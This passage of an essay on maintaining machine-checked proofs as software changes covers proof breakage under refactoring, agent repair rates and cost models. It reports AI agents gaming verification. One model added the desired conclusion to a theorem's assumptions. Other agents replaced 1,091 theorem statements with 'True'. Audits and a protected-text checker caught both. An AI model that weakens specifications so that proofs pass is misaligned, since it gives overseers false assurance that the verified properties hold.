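def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
```

A programmer tidies the code by moving the calculation into a helper:

```
private def helper (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := helper n
```

The function behaves exactly as before. But `unfold lastDigit`, which replaces the name with its definition, used to produce `n % 10` and now produces `helper n`. A proof that begins with `unfold lastDigit` therefore fails if its next step requires `n % 10`.

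Proofs can also break when the program hasn't changed. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of how people build verified software, describes updates to a standard library that break proofs in the projects using it. It also notes that Rocq sometimes names assumptions automatically, so a small edit can change those names and break later steps that refer to them.

Verifiers such as Dafny have a different weakness. Their solvers use heuristics, so renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can make a previously successful proof time out. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, cites reports from Amazon Web Services that this happened in production projects. In one, an authorization engine, the problem grew with the code until it delayed releases.

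### How well agents repair proofs

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured the problem in Lean. They made 458 altered versions of short programs, used Lean to confirm that each behaved like the original, and reran the old proofs unchanged. After changes such as moving code into a helper, 4.3 per cent of the benchmark's hand-written proofs still worked, compared with 13 to 27 per cent of the proofs from three specialised models.

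Most of the broken proofs needed very little repair. For 139 of the failures, the researchers tried adding the helper's name to an existing proof step, as in `unfold lastDigit helper`, and this fixed 109. Repairing proofs may therefore take little effort even when a change to the program breaks most of them. However, the programs were short and the changes local, so the result is weak evidence of how much repair a new algorithm or a different way of storing data would require.

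Real failures are harder to repair. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 on 12 broken Isabelle proofs. Six had failed during the history of real projects, and the other six were working proofs that had been deleted for the test. With up to four attempts, the model restored every deleted proof in every run, but it repaired the historical failures in only 61 to 78 per cent of runs, depending on the setup. Benchmarks that only delete proofs may therefore make maintenance look easier than it is.

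Isabelle accepted 144 of the 180 final results, but in six of these the model had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. In one case, it added the desired conclusion to the theorem's assumptions. Woodcock and colleagues caught the changes with a separate program that compares every protected character with the original. When the model could submit only a new proof body, it made no forbidden changes and succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, compared with 31 when it could edit the whole file. The restriction seems worth two fewer repairs, because it ensures that the theorem hasn't changed.

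### Who decides when the specification changes

Brun and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75 per cent of software updates are not bug fixes. Some of these updates only reorganise code or adapt it to a new platform, but many change what the program should do, so somebody has to change the theorem.

Suppose users want `Largest` to accept an empty array. The precondition has to be removed, and the second postcondition can't hold for an empty array. The method could return 0, return a special "no result" value or report an error. Dafny could verify a program for any of these, so someone who knows what the callers need should choose. Brun and colleagues suggest checking new code against the old specification as well as the new one. Here, the old postconditions should still hold for every array that isn't empty. If that check fails, the change has affected more than the users asked for.

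Agents can then do most of the remaining work. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that automatically repairs a compiler and updates its correctness proofs. Some of its repairs change the formal definition of what programs mean, which is part of the correctness theorem's statement. A person should approve those repairs even if every proof succeeds.

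The share of changes that alter the specification largely determines F. For example, a program might change 50 times a year, with an agent repairing the proof for $20 when the specification stays the same and a person spending five hours, at $100 an hour, when it changes. If five of the changes alter the specification, maintaining the proof costs 45 × $20 + 5 × $500 = $3,400 a year. An hour of human code review for every change would cost $5,000. If ten changes alter the specification, the proof costs $5,800, but it may still be worth the extra $800 if it prevents more errors than the review.

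### Why person-years and agent-days don't compare

Estimates of H and M often come from published projects, whose headline figures can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. *CompCert4Lean*, the six-week translation of the CompCert compiler from Rocq to Lean, illustrates most of the reasons.

According to the paper, the first version of CompCert took about three person-years, and the mature compiler represents several dozen. Three years is 26 times as long as six weeks, and 36 years is more than 300 times as long. But the translation began with a finished design, the right theorems and a complete set of proofs, so neither ratio measures how much faster agents prove things. The agent in the CertiCoq project had a similar head start.

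The six weeks are calendar time. They cover 12,435 recorded agent sessions, many of which ran at once, and intermittent work by one expert. An "agent-day" can mean a day of work by one agent or by a hundred agents.

The supervising expert sent 1,071 messages, of which only three gave technical direction. Nearly 90 per cent organised the work, for example by assigning proofs or scheduling reviews. Choosing what to review, and when, was crucial. Before the main proof work began, the first audit found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with `True`, which Lean can prove in one step. Without that audit, the project would have looked cheaper and finished sooner, but many of its theorems would have been worthless. Reviewing and repairing the definitions took about 59 per cent of all recorded tokens.

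About 3,000 of the sessions have no usage figures, and the paper counts the expert's messages but not the hours. Hickey's account of five weeks' work also gives only a lower bound on human time. *EconCSLib* (2026) reports 986,391 lines of Lean that formalise economics papers, and the computing cost. Its developers had barely started having a person confirm that the Lean theorems match the papers, a check they call expensive. A cost per line from that project would therefore leave out most of the work of accepting the result.

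Cost comparisons should account for which property was proved. Proving that a program never crashes is different from proving that it gives the right answer or keeps secrets, and even one project can combine several levels of assurance. Hickey's title refers to authority "from Application to Silicon", but in the first processor design he submitted, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) came from designs checked in Lean. Agents wrote the rest in an ordinary hardware language. Hickey reports these numbers, but a headline about one person and five weeks leaves them out.

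A team can get better figures by taking one typical module through all five jobs and recording the hours for each, including failed attempts and the audit. It should then reorganise the module's code once and change its specification once, recording the hours for each change. To estimate how much risk a review removes, someone can plant 20 mistakes in copies of the specification and count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 15, and the team believes that 4 per cent of its specifications contain a serious mistake, review would lower that to about 1 per cent. The difference of three percentage points is the (p − q) in the break-even rule.
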